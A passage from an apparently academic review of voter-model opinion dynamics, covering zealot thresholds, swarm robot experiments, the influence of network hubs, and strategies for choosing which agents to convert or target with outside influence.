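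In *Zealots Attack and the Revenge of the Commons*, De Masi, Prasetyo and colleagues (2020) kept A's zealots at 1.25% of 1,000 agents and varied B's from 0 to 50%. They report that the voter rule led to B, the weaker option, only when B's zealots exceeded about 30% of the swarm. That figure applies to large differences in quality. By the condition above, B needs about 26% zealots to gain a majority when A is twice as good, but less than 6% when A is only 10% better. Their indifference curve, a diagonal, also shows that the threshold depends on the difference in quality.

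De Masi and colleagues also used equations to study a majority rule, under which an agent adopts the opinion most common in a small sample. The result then also depends on the starting opinions. As long as B has few zealots, a swarm that starts mostly on either option stays mostly on that option. When the number of B's zealots passes a critical point, the swarm can no longer stay mostly on A and switches abruptly to B.

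Zealots can shift the consensus abruptly. Suppose options A and B are equally good, all zealots back B, and an agent changes its opinion only if two randomly chosen agents both disagree with it. A can still hold a majority of about 71% when zealots make up 17% of the group, but with slightly more zealots its support falls to zero.

Under the majority rule, removing the extra zealots afterwards doesn't bring A back, because a small minority rarely supplies two A supporters at once. Under the voter rule, the 1.25% of zealots for A would be enough to start a recovery. The majority rule resisted zealots better than the voter rule when the options were similar in quality, but the damage was harder to undo once the zealots had succeeded.

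### When few agents adjust to quality

All these thresholds assume that ordinary agents share better options more often. De Masi and colleagues tested what happens if only the zealots do so, while everyone else advertises both options for the same average time. Quality then made practically no difference under the voter rule. The swarm favoured whichever option had more zealots, even if the other was twice as good.

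Prasetyo and colleagues conclude that a group in which only an elite can judge the options is open to manipulation, and that the whole population needs the means to assess quality. The simulation supports the first conclusion, but part of the effect comes from the way the robots work. Longer advertising helps an ordinary supporter of A in two ways, since others hear it more and it waits longer before reconsidering. A zealot never reconsiders, so it has only the first advantage. That advantage is tiny with the timings used in the study, where zealots for the weaker option spend 91% of their time advertising, compared with 95% for zealots whose option is twice as good. If zealots instead advertised in proportion to their option's quality, one zealot for A could balance two for B when A is twice as good (Q = 0.5), even if the rest of the population were indifferent to quality.

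Between these extremes, some ordinary agents adjust to quality and others don't. Let φ be the share of susceptible agents who do. The others pass on B as readily as A, so the average convert to B has weight 1 − φ(1 − Q) instead of Q. If all zealots back B and have weight Q, A dies out at

ζ = φ(1 − Q) / (Q + φ(1 − Q)).

| Susceptible agents who adjust to quality | A dies out, Q = 0.9 | A dies out, Q = 0.5 |
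|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 25% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0% | any share | any share |

A's protection therefore weakens gradually as fewer agents adjust, and it doesn't require all of them to do so. The share needed depends heavily on the difference in quality. Against 5% zealots, an option that is twice as good survives if just over 5% of susceptible agents adjust, but at Q = 0.9, 47% must adjust.

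In later simulations, the same researchers mixed the two kinds of agent and found a similar pattern. They called agents "informed" if they adjusted their advertising to quality and "uninformed" if they didn't. As the share of informed agents fell, the indifference curve turned from a diagonal into a vertical line, meaning that quality mattered less and less. A small share of informed agents was enough for the better option to win when the options differed clearly, but it took many more when the options were similar.

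The researchers repeated some of these tests with Kilobots, which are small, cheap robots that communicate by infrared light. Twenty robots used the voter rule and forty used the majority rule, in runs of 20 minutes. Transmitters under the floor sent the robots each site's quality. As in the simulations, maintaining support for B took more zealots as A improved, but only if the ordinary robots were informed.

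These experiments show that the mechanism works on real hardware, but they are too coarse to locate a threshold precisely. A single zealot is 5% of a swarm of 20, and the tests used batches of only five runs. The problem was worse under the majority rule, because some settings had two possible outcomes. The average of about 40% recorded in those settings combined the two outcomes, and the swarm would not settle at that level.

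To be informed in this sense, a robot only has to measure its own site and doesn't have to recognise zealots. The tests gave the robots a reliable signal of quality, so they don't show how many people in a real dispute could recognise the better option, or would share it more often if they did.

Even a fully informed group can be pulled towards the weaker option if that option is easier to come across. Zakir and colleagues studied robots that occasionally ignored their neighbours and adopted the colour of the floor tile beneath them. If the worse colour covered more of the floor, these observations favoured it. Zakir and colleagues show that such observations, tampered messages and zealots can all take the same form in the equations.

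In the well-mixed model above, updates from outside the group correspond exactly to zealots. Suppose nobody is a zealot, Q is 0.9, and 12% of updates come from outside the group, with five-sixths of them favouring B. The steady state is the same as with 10% zealots for B and 2% for A, so A again ends up with 34%. Zakir and colleagues found that a different rule, cross-inhibition, works better under such biases. A later section explains this rule.

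## Why hubs count for more, and when they do not

The thresholds in the previous section apply to a population where everyone can copy everyone else, so 50 zealots have the same effect whoever they are. On a network, some agents reach far more people than others, so the zealots' degree (how many connections each has) can matter as much as their number.

### Why copying favours hubs

For example, a network might have 900 agents, of whom 800 have 8 neighbours each and 100 are hubs with 64 neighbours each. The links are otherwise random, so an agent's degree (its number of neighbours) is unrelated to the degrees of its neighbours. Researchers call such networks uncorrelated. Hubs are only 11% of the agents, but they hold 6,400 of the 12,800 link ends. An agent that copies a random neighbour follows one of its links to the other end, so it copies a hub half the time.

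Although the plain share of agents holding A can drift in such a network, Sood and colleagues found a quantity that does stay constant on average when the options are equally good. It counts link ends instead of agents:

ω = (sum of the degrees of all agents holding A) / (sum of all degrees).

ω is constant because the expected transfers between any two linked agents who disagree cancel out. If the agents have degrees j and k, the first copies the second at the next update with probability 1/N × 1/j. When it does, j link ends change sides, so the expected transfer is j × 1/(N·j) = 1/N link ends. In the other direction, the expected transfer is k × 1/(N·k), which is also 1/N. A hub rarely copies any particular neighbour, but proportionally more link ends change sides when it does.

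At consensus, ω is either 1 or 0, so the probability that A wins equals the starting value of ω. This holds on any network with two-way links, because the argument doesn't depend on how the links are arranged. A group's influence in the voter model is its edge share, meaning its fraction of all link ends.

In the example network, one hub has 64 of the 12,800 link ends, or 0.5%, the same as eight ordinary agents together. So a new opinion that starts with one hub is exactly as likely to take over the network as one that starts with eight ordinary agents.

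The early steps differ, though. On average, neighbours copy an agent k/μ₁ times per unit of time, where k is its degree and μ₁ is the mean degree of the network, here 14.2. A hub is therefore copied 4.5 times and an ordinary agent 0.56 times in the period in which each updates its own opinion once. A lone hub has an 18% chance of switching before anyone copies it, which would end the new opinion at once. For eight scattered ordinary agents, the chance that all switch before anyone copies them is 3%. The hub's opinion is more likely than theirs to die immediately, but also more likely to spread quickly at first, and the chances of final victory are equal.

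The extreme case is a star, in which a central hub is linked to 100 other nodes (the leaves) that have no other links. The hub holds half of all link ends, so an opinion held by the hub alone takes over with probability 1/2. On average, half of the leaves have copied the hub by the time it first updates, so the leaf it then copies has a 1/2 chance of sharing its opinion.

Fotouhi and Rabbat (2013), in *Voter Model with Arbitrary Degree Dependence*, consider this result too low because they expect an opinion leader at the centre of a group to win more often than its followers combined. They let listeners weight each neighbour by a function f(k) of its degree k, and find that on uncorrelated networks an agent then counts in proportion to k·f(k). If people trust sources in proportion to their number of contacts, f(k) = k, and one hub in the example network counts as much as 64 ordinary agents.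 If they trust sources in inverse proportion to their number of contacts, f(k) = 1/k, and every agent counts the same. The prediction matched their simulations of 1,500 agents with f(k) = k^0.8.

This weighting makes no difference on the star, since a leaf has only one neighbour to copy. Fotouhi and Rabbat therefore also let agents take their own current opinion into account. If agents weight every opinion by degree, including their own, the chance that the hub's opinion wins on a large star rises to about two-thirds. But if they count their own opinion as one more neighbour's, it falls to about one-third, because each leaf keeps its own opinion half the time instead of copying the hub.

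### Who starts the interaction

In the voter model, the agent picked first is the listener, who copies the other agent. *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs* (Antal, Redner and Sood, 2006) compares this rule with two others. In the invasion process, the agent picked first is the speaker. In link dynamics, a link is picked, and one of the two agents it connects, chosen at random, copies the other.

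In the example network, the three rules give very different chances that a lone newcomer's opinion takes over:

| Rule | Picked first | Newcomer is a hub (degree 64) | Newcomer is an ordinary agent (degree 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter model | the listener | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| Link dynamics | a link | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Invasion process | the speaker | 0.015% | 0.12% |

In the voter model, an opinion that starts at a hub is eight times as likely to take over as one that starts at an ordinary agent. In the invasion process, it is one-eighth as likely. On the star with 100 leaves, an opinion that starts at the hub has a one-half chance of taking over in the voter model and about a 1 in 10,000 chance in the invasion process.

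Antal and colleagues explain the reversal by how likely others are to copy a newcomer before it changes its own opinion. In the voter model, everyone copies a neighbour equally often, so a hub has an advantage because more neighbours may copy it. Hubs are at a disadvantage in the invasion process, where everyone imposes their opinion on a neighbour equally often, because more neighbours may overwrite a hub's opinion. In link dynamics, a hub is both copied and overwritten more often, and the two effects cancel.

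The analysis also covers newcomers whose opinion is slightly better. In the formulas below, s is the size of that advantage, μ₂ is the mean of the squared degrees, and μ₋₁ is the mean of 1/k, where k is a node's degree.

| Rule | Equally good opinion | Slightly better opinion, large network |
|---|---|---|
| Voter model | k/(N·μ₁) | s·k·μ₁/μ₂ |
| Link dynamics | 1/N | s |
| Invasion process | 1/(N·k·μ₋₁) | s/(k·μ₋₁) |

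The formulas for equally good opinions are exact on any network with two-way links. When one opinion has an advantage, the formula for link dynamics still holds on any network, but those for the voter model and the invasion process assume uncorrelated degrees. Antal and colleagues tested the latter two on power-law networks of 1,000 nodes with a mean degree of 8 and an exponent of 2.5. The advantage s ranged from 0.01 to 0.08 in the voter model and from 0.004 to 0.016 in the invasion process. As predicted, a newcomer's chance of taking over rose in proportion to its degree in the voter model and fell in inverse proportion to it in the invasion process.

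Real conversations probably mix the two, since people sometimes ask and sometimes volunteer. In *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process*, Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) let each step follow the voter rule or the invasion rule at random. They proved that with an even mixture, an equally good newcomer takes over with probability exactly 1/N, wherever it starts and whatever the network. This is because any two linked agents are then equally likely to copy each other. If their degrees are j and k, the first copies the second with probability 1/(N·j) under the voter rule and 1/(N·k) under the invasion rule, and the average of the two stays the same when j and k are swapped.

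Under other mixtures, the probability that a newcomer takes over need not lie between its values under the two pure rules. In one of their examples, five agents have degrees 1, 4, 2, 3 and 2. A newcomer at one of the agents of degree 2 takes over with probability 16.7% under the voter rule and 19.4% under the invasion rule, but 20% under the even mixture.

### What carries over to zealots

All these results concern newcomers who can be converted. A zealot can't be, so it matters how often others copy it but not how often it would have copied them.

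| Rule | Times others copy an agent of degree k, per unit of time | Times it copies others, if susceptible | Newcomer's chance | Zealot's pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter model | k/μ₁ | 1 | proportional to k | proportional to k |
| Link dynamics | k/μ₁ | k/μ₁ | the same for every k | proportional to k |
| Invasion process | 1 | k/μ₁ | proportional to 1/k | the same for every k |

A hub is therefore never a bad position for a zealot on an uncorrelated network. In the invasion process it is no better than any other position. In link dynamics it helps a zealot, even though it gives an ordinary newcomer no advantage. It also helps a zealot under the even mixture, where a newcomer's degree makes no difference. In the example network, others then copy a zealot at a hub about 3.5 times as often as a zealot at an ordinary node.

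The last column follows from the equations that Sood and colleagues use for susceptible agents, once some agents stay fixed. In the voter model on an uncorrelated network, an updating agent of any degree copies A with probability ω. In the long run, susceptible agents of every degree therefore hold A with the same probability ω. Let E_A and E_B be the edge shares of the zealots for A and B. Then

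ω = E_A + (1 − E_A − E_B)·ω, which gives ω = E_A / (E_A + E_B).

This is the earlier ratio formula for equally good options, with edge shares in place of head counts. If one hub in the example network is a zealot for A and two ordinary agents are zealots for B, the edge shares are in the ratio 64 to 16, and A averages 80% of the susceptible agents. A also averages 80% under link dynamics, because hubs update more often but this doesn't change whom they copy. In the invasion process only the head count matters, and A averages one-third.

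Edge share is less reliable for zealots than for newcomers, because the formula for zealots assumes that degrees are uncorrelated and neighbourhoods are alike. Suppose ten agents stand in a line, with a zealot for A at one end and a zealot for B right next to it. The zealot for B has two neighbours and the zealot for A has one, so the formula gives A an average support of one-third. But A gets no support from the other eight agents, because their only connection to the zealot for A is through the zealot for B, who never changes opinion.

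*Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010) studies a model with stubborn agents that includes the voter model with zealots as a special case. It shows that each ordinary agent's expected long-run opinion is a weighted average of its neighbours' expected opinions. Solving these equations together gives the exact effect of any placement of stubborn agents on a particular network, so finding the best positions takes more than ranking agents by degree (the next section covers this).

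Klamser and Wiedermann (2016), in *Zealotry Effects on Opinion Dynamics in the Adaptive Voter Model*, simulated agents who can rewire their links as well as change their opinions. When rewiring was rare enough for the network to stay connected, a low density of zealots was enough to spread their opinion to everyone. When rewiring was so frequent that the network tended to fragment, zealots needed more links than ordinary agents to spread their opinion efficiently. This suggests that agents who want to resist zealots could rewire more often or have more connections.

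The later section on social bots discusses which of the three rules best describes an online platform. Another later section covers hub zealots who back the weaker option. Njougouo and colleagues found that, in this case, the zealots' position in the network can decide the outcome.

### Effective population size

Hubs also make the outcome more random. When an ordinary agent in the example network changes its mind, 8 of the 12,800 link ends change sides. When a hub does, 64 do. The random variation this causes grows with the square of the step, so the 100 hubs account for 89% of it. Sood and colleagues express the effect as an effective population size,

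N_eff = N·μ₁²/μ₂,

the number of agents in a fully linked group whose opinion would fluctuate as much. The example network has an effective size of about 356, although it has 900 agents. Redner gives the intuition: a few hubs control many neighbours of low degree, so there are fewer independent voters than agents.

As a result, consensus comes sooner. Without zealots, and with the link ends evenly split between equally good options, the average time to consensus is N_eff × ln 2. This is about 246 units of time for the example network, compared with 624 for 900 agents all linked to one another.

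The process has two stages. In one of Sood and colleagues' simulations, a power-law network of 200,000 agents with exponent 2.5 started with all agents of above-average degree holding one opinion and everyone else holding the other. Within two units of time, each opinion was about equally common among low-degree and high-degree agents. Chance then decided which opinion won, which took 1,742 units. A fully linked group of that size would take about 139,000 units on average to reach consensus from an even split.

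In power-law networks with an exponent γ above 3, the effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents, N. When γ is between 2 and 3, it grows only as N^(2(γ−2)/(γ−1)), so the gap between real and effective size widens as the network grows. With γ = 2.5 this is N^(2/3), so a network with 1,000 times as many agents has only 100 times the effective size. One simulated network with this exponent had 10,000 agents and an effective size of about 1,230. Sood and colleagues also tested a type of network in which neighbours' degrees are correlated. Consensus times there were within 15% of those on uncorrelated networks, so how unequal the degrees are seems to matter much more than who links to whom.

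A smaller effective size makes the better option less likely to win. Its chance of winning from an even split is about 1/(1 + e^(−sN/2)), as given in an earlier section, and N_eff replaces N on an uneven network. With an advantage of 1% (s = 0.01), the better option wins 99% of the time among 900 fully linked agents, but only 86% of the time in the example network.

A better option that starts with a single supporter is also usually less likely to take over when the network has hubs. If s is 0.02, its chance is about 2% when all degrees are equal. In the example network, the chance is 0.4% if the first supporter is an ordinary agent and 3.5% if it is a hub. Since most agents are ordinary, the chance from a random starting point is only 0.8%. The voter formula in the table above implies that the option does as well as in an equal-degree network if its first supporter has degree μ₂/μ₁, the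 average degree of a randomly chosen neighbour. That is 36 here, compared with 8 for a typical agent.

By the same arithmetic, unequal degrees change the swings that opposing zealots allow. If we add zealots to Sood and colleagues' approximation and assume that they hold only a small share of the link ends, a zealot of degree k limits the swings about as well as k/(μ₂/μ₁) zealots in a fully linked group. In the example network, an ordinary zealot counts as 8/36, or 0.22, and a hub zealot as 64/36, or 1.8.

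With four zealots on each side, the average opinion is 50% in both the fully linked group and the example network, but the spread around it differs. In the fully linked group, the standard deviation is about 17 percentage points. In the example network, it is about 30 points with ordinary zealots, close to the figure for one zealot on each side in the fully linked group, and about 13 with hub zealots. Keeping a network with hubs near an even split therefore takes either many more zealots or better-connected ones.

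### Hubs and the accuracy of majorities

Larger swings matter if the group has to vote. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* examines how often the majority is right when one option is correct and most of the leaders, who are zealots, back it. Every other voter can hear all the leaders, so the leaders are not placed at hubs. Voters begin without reliable information of their own. They adopt the opinion of a neighbour or leader with probability r and the opposite opinion with probability 1 − r, and they vote after doing this for a long time.

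Braha and de Aguiar simulated 501 voters with an average of 8 neighbours each. They compared networks with hubs (grown by a rule that favours well-connected agents) with random networks, rings and "small-world" networks, which are rings with a few links redirected at random. They generated 1,000 networks for each setting, except for the ring, which has only one form and was run 1,000 times. In each run, they sampled the vote 1,000 times after 1,000 warm-up rounds. The opposing leaders' influence was always in the ratio 5 to 2, at three levels equivalent to 0.75 leaders against 0.3, 2.5 against 1, and 5 against 2 in a fully linked group. Conformity r ranged from 0.8 to 1.

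When r = 1, an individual voter ends up right 5/7 (71%) of the time, at every level of leader influence and on every network. Only the correlation between votes changes how often the majority is right. In a large, fully linked electorate, the formula gives a correct majority 74% of the time with the weakest leaders, 82% with the middle pair and 89% with the strongest. If voters heard only the leaders and not one another, their votes would be independent, and 501 votes that were each right 71% of the time would produce the right majority practically every time. Because voters do hear one another, two voters' opinions have a correlation of 1/8 even with the strongest leaders, so the vote share varies as much as it would with only about 8 independent voters.

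Purely random networks behaved almost exactly like the fully linked group. Networks with hubs had higher correlations between voters and a less accurate majority at all three levels of leader influence and across the whole range of r. Rings and small-world networks had lower correlations and a more accurate majority, although the small-world advantage shrank as more links were redirected. The differences between networks were moderate. With the strongest leaders, the majority on all four types was still right more often than a single voter, but less often than if voters had never talked to one another.

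Braha and de Aguiar suggest that hubs act as secondary opinion leaders, since many voters copy the same few agents. The design adds to this effect, because a hub has so many neighbours that it seldom copies the leaders. With the strongest pair, a voter with 4 neighbours copies a leader in 2.7% of its updates, compared with 0.2% for a voter with 60 neighbours.

Conformity has a much larger effect than network type. In a fully linked group of 501 voters with the strongest leaders, lowering r from 1 to 0.99 reduces an individual's accuracy from 71% to 59%. Braha and de Aguiar prove that for any fixed r between 0.5 and 1, the majority's accuracy approaches 50% as the electorate grows.

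The harm done by hubs also depends on most leaders backing the right option. The model treats the two options symmetrically, so having five leaders back the wrong option and two the right one would reverse every result. Stronger correlation would then make the majority right more often, because larger swings away from a wrong average would sometimes give the right option a majority.

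## Choosing which agents to commit or persuade

Suppose a camp can afford to work on ten people in a network of a thousand. Which ten it should choose depends on what it does with them. It can turn them into zealots. Or it can stay outside the network, as a newspaper or a party does, and add its own voice to those its targets already hear. They then remain open to change and go on copying their friends as well. The two options here are equally good. (Later sections cover placement when one option is worse, and placement in groups of language models.)

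### Turning members into zealots

On an uncorrelated network, a converted agent's influence on the others is proportional to its degree, so if ten agents can be converted, the best choice is the ten with the most links. Moeinifar and Gündüç (2021), in *Zealots’ effect on opinion dynamics in complex networks*, tested how zealots' degree trades off against their number. They used a power-law network of 1,024 agents that started evenly split between the two opinions, and all the zealots held the same opinion. When every zealot had degree 8, doubling their number cut the time to consensus by about 56%.

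They then compared groups of zealots of different sizes but with nearly the same total number of links. Ten zealots of degree 13 (130 links) moved the network towards consensus at the same pace as 16 of degree 8 (128 links). Four hubs with more than 100 links each did as well as 64 zealots of degree 8. By the same rule, one zealot of degree 64 matches eight of degree 8, the example in their summary.

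Total links also decided the outcome when the camps opposed each other. Four hubs with about 250 links in total drew with 32 zealots of degree 8. Against 64 such zealots, the hubs' side lost by about 65% to 35%. The edge-share formula predicts 67% for the larger camp, while counting zealots, 64 against 4, would predict 94%.

Moeinifar and Gündüç also found faster consensus when the zealots had high closeness, meaning short paths to everyone else. But they don't report holding degree fixed in that test, and hubs tend to have short paths, so this may again be the effect of degree. On a real co-authorship network, even 128 zealots never brought about consensus. They attribute this to low density, but the network had only 1,144 links for 2,288 authors, too few to connect them all, so many authors had no path to any zealot.

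### Adding an outside voice

*Opinion control in complex networks* (Masuda, 2015) analyzes zealots who are outside the network and influence only chosen members. The weight of a zealot's link to a target is called its gain, and ordinary links have weight 1. A target with four ordinary links and a link to one zealot with gain 1 therefore copies the zealot in a fifth of its updates.

Let u_i be the long-run probability that agent i holds A. Then

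u_i = (p_A,i + Σ_j w_ji·u_j) / (k_i + p_A,i + p_B,i),

where w_ji is the weight with which i listens to j, k_i is the sum of those weights, and p_A,i and p_B,i are the gains of the two zealots on i. The top line adds up the sources that hold A, and the bottom line adds up all sources. These are the exact weighted-average equations from the previous section, with the outside zealots added as sources. To solve them, Masuda starts every u_i at one half and recomputes them all again and again until they settle.

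The star from the previous section, with a hub and 100 leaves, is small enough to solve by hand. Say B's zealot speaks to one leaf and A's zealot speaks to the hub, both with gain 1. Call the hub's probability h. Ninety-nine leaves copy only the hub, so they also hold A with probability h. The remaining leaf copies the hub half the time and B's zealot half the time, so it has h/2. The hub has 101 sources, which gives

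101h = 1 + 99h + h/2,

and h is 2/3. If A had converted the hub instead, the 99 leaves would hold A permanently.

Masuda also solved the star for unequal gains. In a very large star where B's zealot speaks to one leaf with gain 1, A's average share is:

| A's gain | A speaks to the hub | A speaks to the same leaf as B | A speaks to another leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% | 9% | 15% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% | 50% |
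| 10 | 95% | 91% | 65% |

The hub is the best target in every row. If the hub is unavailable, the best leaf depends on which camp has more influence. With gain 10, A should target B's leaf, because that leaf then copies B's zealot in only one update out of 12 and B has no other way to influence the network. With gain 0.1, B's zealot would outweigh A's on that leaf, so A does better on a separate leaf.

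### Why degree matters less for an outsider

A hub has many listeners, but it also has many sources, so it seldom copies the outsider. These two effects pull in opposite directions. If the untargeted agents all have roughly the same average opinion, Masuda's equation implies that a zealot with gain p who speaks to an agent of degree k has a pull on the rest of the network of

p·k/(p + k),

and A's share is its total pull divided by that of both camps. When p is small compared with k, this is close to p, and degree hardly matters. When p is very large, it is close to k, which is the pull of a converted member.

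The network from the previous section, with hubs of degree 64 and ordinary agents of degree 8, shows the range. Suppose A always picks hubs and B picks the same number of ordinary agents:

| Method | Pull through one hub | Pull through one ordinary agent | A's share of the untargeted agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside zealot, gain 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 53% |
| Outside zealot, gain 10 | 8.6 | 4.4 | 66% |
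| Outside zealot, gain 100 | 39 | 7.4 | 84% |
| Conversion | 64 | 8 | 89% |

Targeting the hubs is a good strategy for a camp that can dominate the influences on its targets, but it gains only about three percentage points for a camp that is one influence among many.

The best choice of targets also depends on the copying rule. Masuda suggests that low-degree targets may be better under the invasion process, where the speaker is picked first, and that degree may be irrelevant under link dynamics. The previous section's results for newcomers support both suggestions for a quiet outsider who speaks to each target at a fixed rate.

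### Tests on four networks

Masuda then let each camp speak to ten agents in an artificial network of 200 agents and in three real ones: 379 scientists linked by papers they had written together, a university e-mail network of 1,133, and an online network of 1,294 students. B's ten were random. A's were either the hubs, meaning the ten agents with the most links, or a set found by trial and error. The trial-and-error search started from ten random agents, swapped one at a time, and kept each swap that raised A's share. It took 20,000 attempted swaps, or 50,000 on the online network. Only the online network had one-way links, so its hubs were the agents who directly influenced the most others.

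| Network | Gain 1: hubs / optimised | Gain 10: hubs / optimised | Gain 100: hubs / optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, power-law | 57.4% / 57.6% | 70.3% / 71.3% | 79.3% / 81.0% |
| Co-authorship | 58.0% / 59.9% | 68.6% / 74.4% | 76.5% / 86.9% |
| E-mail | 57.0% / 57.0% | 67.0% / 67.9% | 84.0% / 86.0% |
| Online, one-way links | 67.8% / 89.6% | 81.1% / 89.8% | 92.9% / 94.7% |

On the artificial and e-mail networks, targeting the hubs works almost as well as targeting the optimised set. At gain 1, this is weaker support for choosing hubs than it seems, because even the best set found does only seven or eight points better than ten random targets, which would give A about 50% on average. A small improvement is expected when the outside influence is this weak.

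Targeting hubs works less well in the co-authorship network, particularly at high gain. Masuda found that several agents there, some with few links, gave A a larger share when targeted alone than the biggest hub did. A likely reason is that prolific scientists often write with one another, so ten hubs may reach mostly the same people. *Adding links wisely* (2025) offers some support for spreading targets out. It studies an influencer who chooses whom to link to, and finds that the best targets on a symmetric ring of equally stubborn agents are well separated.

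The comparison also slightly favors the search. It took B's ten chosen agents as input and could adjust its selection to them, whereas the list of hubs was the same whatever B did. Part of the gap between the two columns therefore comes from having information about the opponent's plan.

### When links run one way

On the online network at gain 1, A won 89.6% with the optimised targets and 67.8% with the hubs, using the same budget.

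Edge share works because an agent with two-way links hears exactly as many others as hear it. With one-way links, the two numbers can differ widely. An account may have 100 followers who each follow 500 others and have no followers themselves. Its opinion can reach only those 100 people, and they seldom copy it. Another account may have a single follower, an editor who follows nobody else and has 10,000 followers of her own. The second account has far more influence, although it would rank almost last by number of direct followers.

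An agent's influence is the chance that an opinion held at first by that agent alone would take over the whole network. On a two-way network this chance is proportional to the agent's degree, but on a one-way network it depends on who follows the agent, who follows those followers, and so on. Masuda's equations imply that, for a quiet outsider, a target's value is its influence divided by the total weight of the sources it listens to. Degree cancels out of this ratio on a two-way network, which gives the result above for small gains. On a one-way network large differences remain, and the best targets are agents with high influence who listen to few others.

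This probably also explains why the hubs nearly catch up at gain 100. At that gain, a zealot outweighs a target's other sources, so the number of other sources no longer matters much.

### Finding a good set

There are more than 10^24 ways to choose ten targets from 1,294 agents, too many to try them all. *A Generalisation of Voter Model* (2024) proves that a closely related problem, choosing starting supporters to maximise adoption at a given time, is computationally hard. The proof extends to supporters who never change their minds. So there is probably no fast method that always finds the best set.

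A simple greedy algorithm gets reasonably close to the best set of targets. It picks the single best target, then the best one to add, and so on until the budget runs out. Yildiz, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2013) proposed it in *Binary Opinion Dynamics with Stubborn Agents* for placing zealots in the voter model when the opponent's positions are known. As Masuda notes, they analysed it in theory but did not test it on networks.

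The greedy method works because adding zealots has diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Every agent's opinion traces back to a zealot, and a new zealot for A changes the result only for chains of copying that would otherwise have ended at B. The more zealots A already has, the fewer such chains remain. When a quantity has diminishing returns and never falls as targets are added, the greedy method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. If the best ten targets would raise A from 50% to 90%, the ten chosen greedily would raise it to at least 75%.

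*Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents Under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Hunter and Zaman, 2018) proves the same guarantee for an outside zealot in a model where opinions range from 0 to 1. People in the model can also grow more stubborn over time, which doesn't change their final opinions as long as they don't stop listening too soon. The guarantee covers only the average opinion. A campaign may instead care about how many people's opinions pass some threshold, such as the point at which they would vote or join a protest, and the guarantee doesn't cover that number.

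Hunter and Zaman applied the method to Twitter users who had discussed Brexit (about 105,000 people) or the French yellow-vest protests (about 40,000). A full greedy search on networks of this size can take weeks, so they first ranked users by harmonic influence centrality and searched only among the top ones. This score is the change in average opinion when one agent's opinion is fixed at the opposite end of the scale, and it accounts for one-way links and the opponents' positions. *Message passing optimization of Harmonic Influence Centrality* (2013) shows how to compute it. Hunter and Zaman report that a few well-placed zealots shifted the average noticeably, and that the greedy choice beat several simpler rules. They calculated these shifts on real follower networks, using opinions that a neural network estimated from tweets, and did not test them in an actual campaign.

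### Biased voters and small budgets

The calculations so far treat all susceptible agents as equally open to both options. In *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model*, Romero Moreno, Manino and colleagues (2020) asked how an outside campaigner for A should divide a budget when some voters are biased against A. A voter with bias q who is about to copy A refuses with probability q. The paper calls these voters zealots, but unlike true zealots they can change their minds. The campaigner can give each voter any amount of attention and has no rival.

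Each unit of the budget has more effect on a voter who is less biased and who holds A less often. When the budget is small, ordinary voters are the better targets because they accept any opinion they encounter. As the budget grows, most ordinary voters come to hold A, leaving mainly biased voters to win over.

If everyone is linked to everyone, the switch has an exact formula. Let β be the budget, measured as the campaigner's average weight with a voter relative to the combined weight of the voter's contacts, and let ρ be the share of biased voters. Biased voters should get more than ordinary ones as long as q is below

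1 − 1/(1 + β/ρ)².

With 20% biased voters and a budget of 5%, that limit is 36%, and by the same equations anyone with a bias above 42% should get none of the budget. With a budget of 20%, the two limits rise to 75% and 80%.

On power-law networks, an agent's degree also matters. Romero Moreno and colleagues simulated 5,000 agents with about four links each, a fifth of them biased. With a modest budget and a bias of 0.3, the best plan allocated more to hubs in both groups. With a bias of 0.5, it left out biased hubs but still favoured hubs among ordinary voters. With a bias of 0.9, the whole budget went to ordinary voters with few links.

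A campaigner with weight 0.25 gets 11% of the attention of a voter with two contacts, but only 0.4% of the attention of a hub with 60. If nobody resists, the hub makes up for this because many others copy it and are copied in turn. But each refusal along the way reduces that onward influence, while the direct effect on the target stays the same. The more people resist, the more the direct effect counts, and it is largest for voters with few contacts. The case for targeting these voters is weaker when the budget is large, because a voter with two contacts soon hears little besides the campaigner and further spending on that voter is wasted, whereas a hub can absorb much more.

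*Resisting Influence* (2018) found the same reversal in a model where agents spontaneously return to their original opinion with some probability. Hubs were the best targets when that probability was low, but agents with the fewest links were better when it was high. Targeting hubs is therefore the wrong strategy for a campaigner with few resources in a resistant population, even if the network is two-way and the campaigner knows it perfectly.

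### Opponents who respond and networks nobody has mapped

A real opponent may move its own resources in response. *Speaking of Opinions* (Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent, 2026) reviews work on this and describes two strategies against an opponent whose targets are known and fixed: "shadowing", which targets the same agents as the opponent, and "shielding", which targets those agents' neighbours to stop the opponent's influence from spreading. When both campaigners have little influence compared with ordinary contacts, shadowing has the larger effect, and the best allocation doesn't depend on degree. Estrada and colleagues call this surprising, but it fits the result that an outsider with little influence gains little from targeting hubs. Shadowing is less useful against an opponent who spreads its budget evenly, since there is no particular group to target. The star also suggests a limit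 to shadowing, since the weaker camp did better there by avoiding B's leaf.

Much less is known about what happens when two campaigners both adapt. Estrada and colleagues describe a study by Cai and colleagues in which each side chooses when to start campaigning before a vote on a fixed date. A side that waits can spend more per unit of time, but its message has less time to spread. In that study, the side with the larger budget should start earlier, and when budgets are small, spending should go to low-degree agents. The study mainly addresses timing. Masuda described how two adapting campaigners choose targets as an open question in 2015, and Romero Moreno and colleagues still listed it as future work in 2020.

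Almost all of these methods also need a full map of the network, and Estrada and colleagues note that most work on manipulation assumes one. Without a map, a camp that converts members can still do better than choosing at random by asking randomly chosen people to name a contact and converting that contact. In the network with hubs of degree 64, random members have 14 links on average, while their randomly chosen contacts have 36, so the same number of converts gives the camp about 2.5 times the edge share. This approach does little for an outside voice with gain 1, because its pull is nearly the same through a hub as through anyone else. It can also fail on one-way networks, where the accounts people name may have many followers but little influence beyond those followers.

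## When hub zealots make the weaker option win

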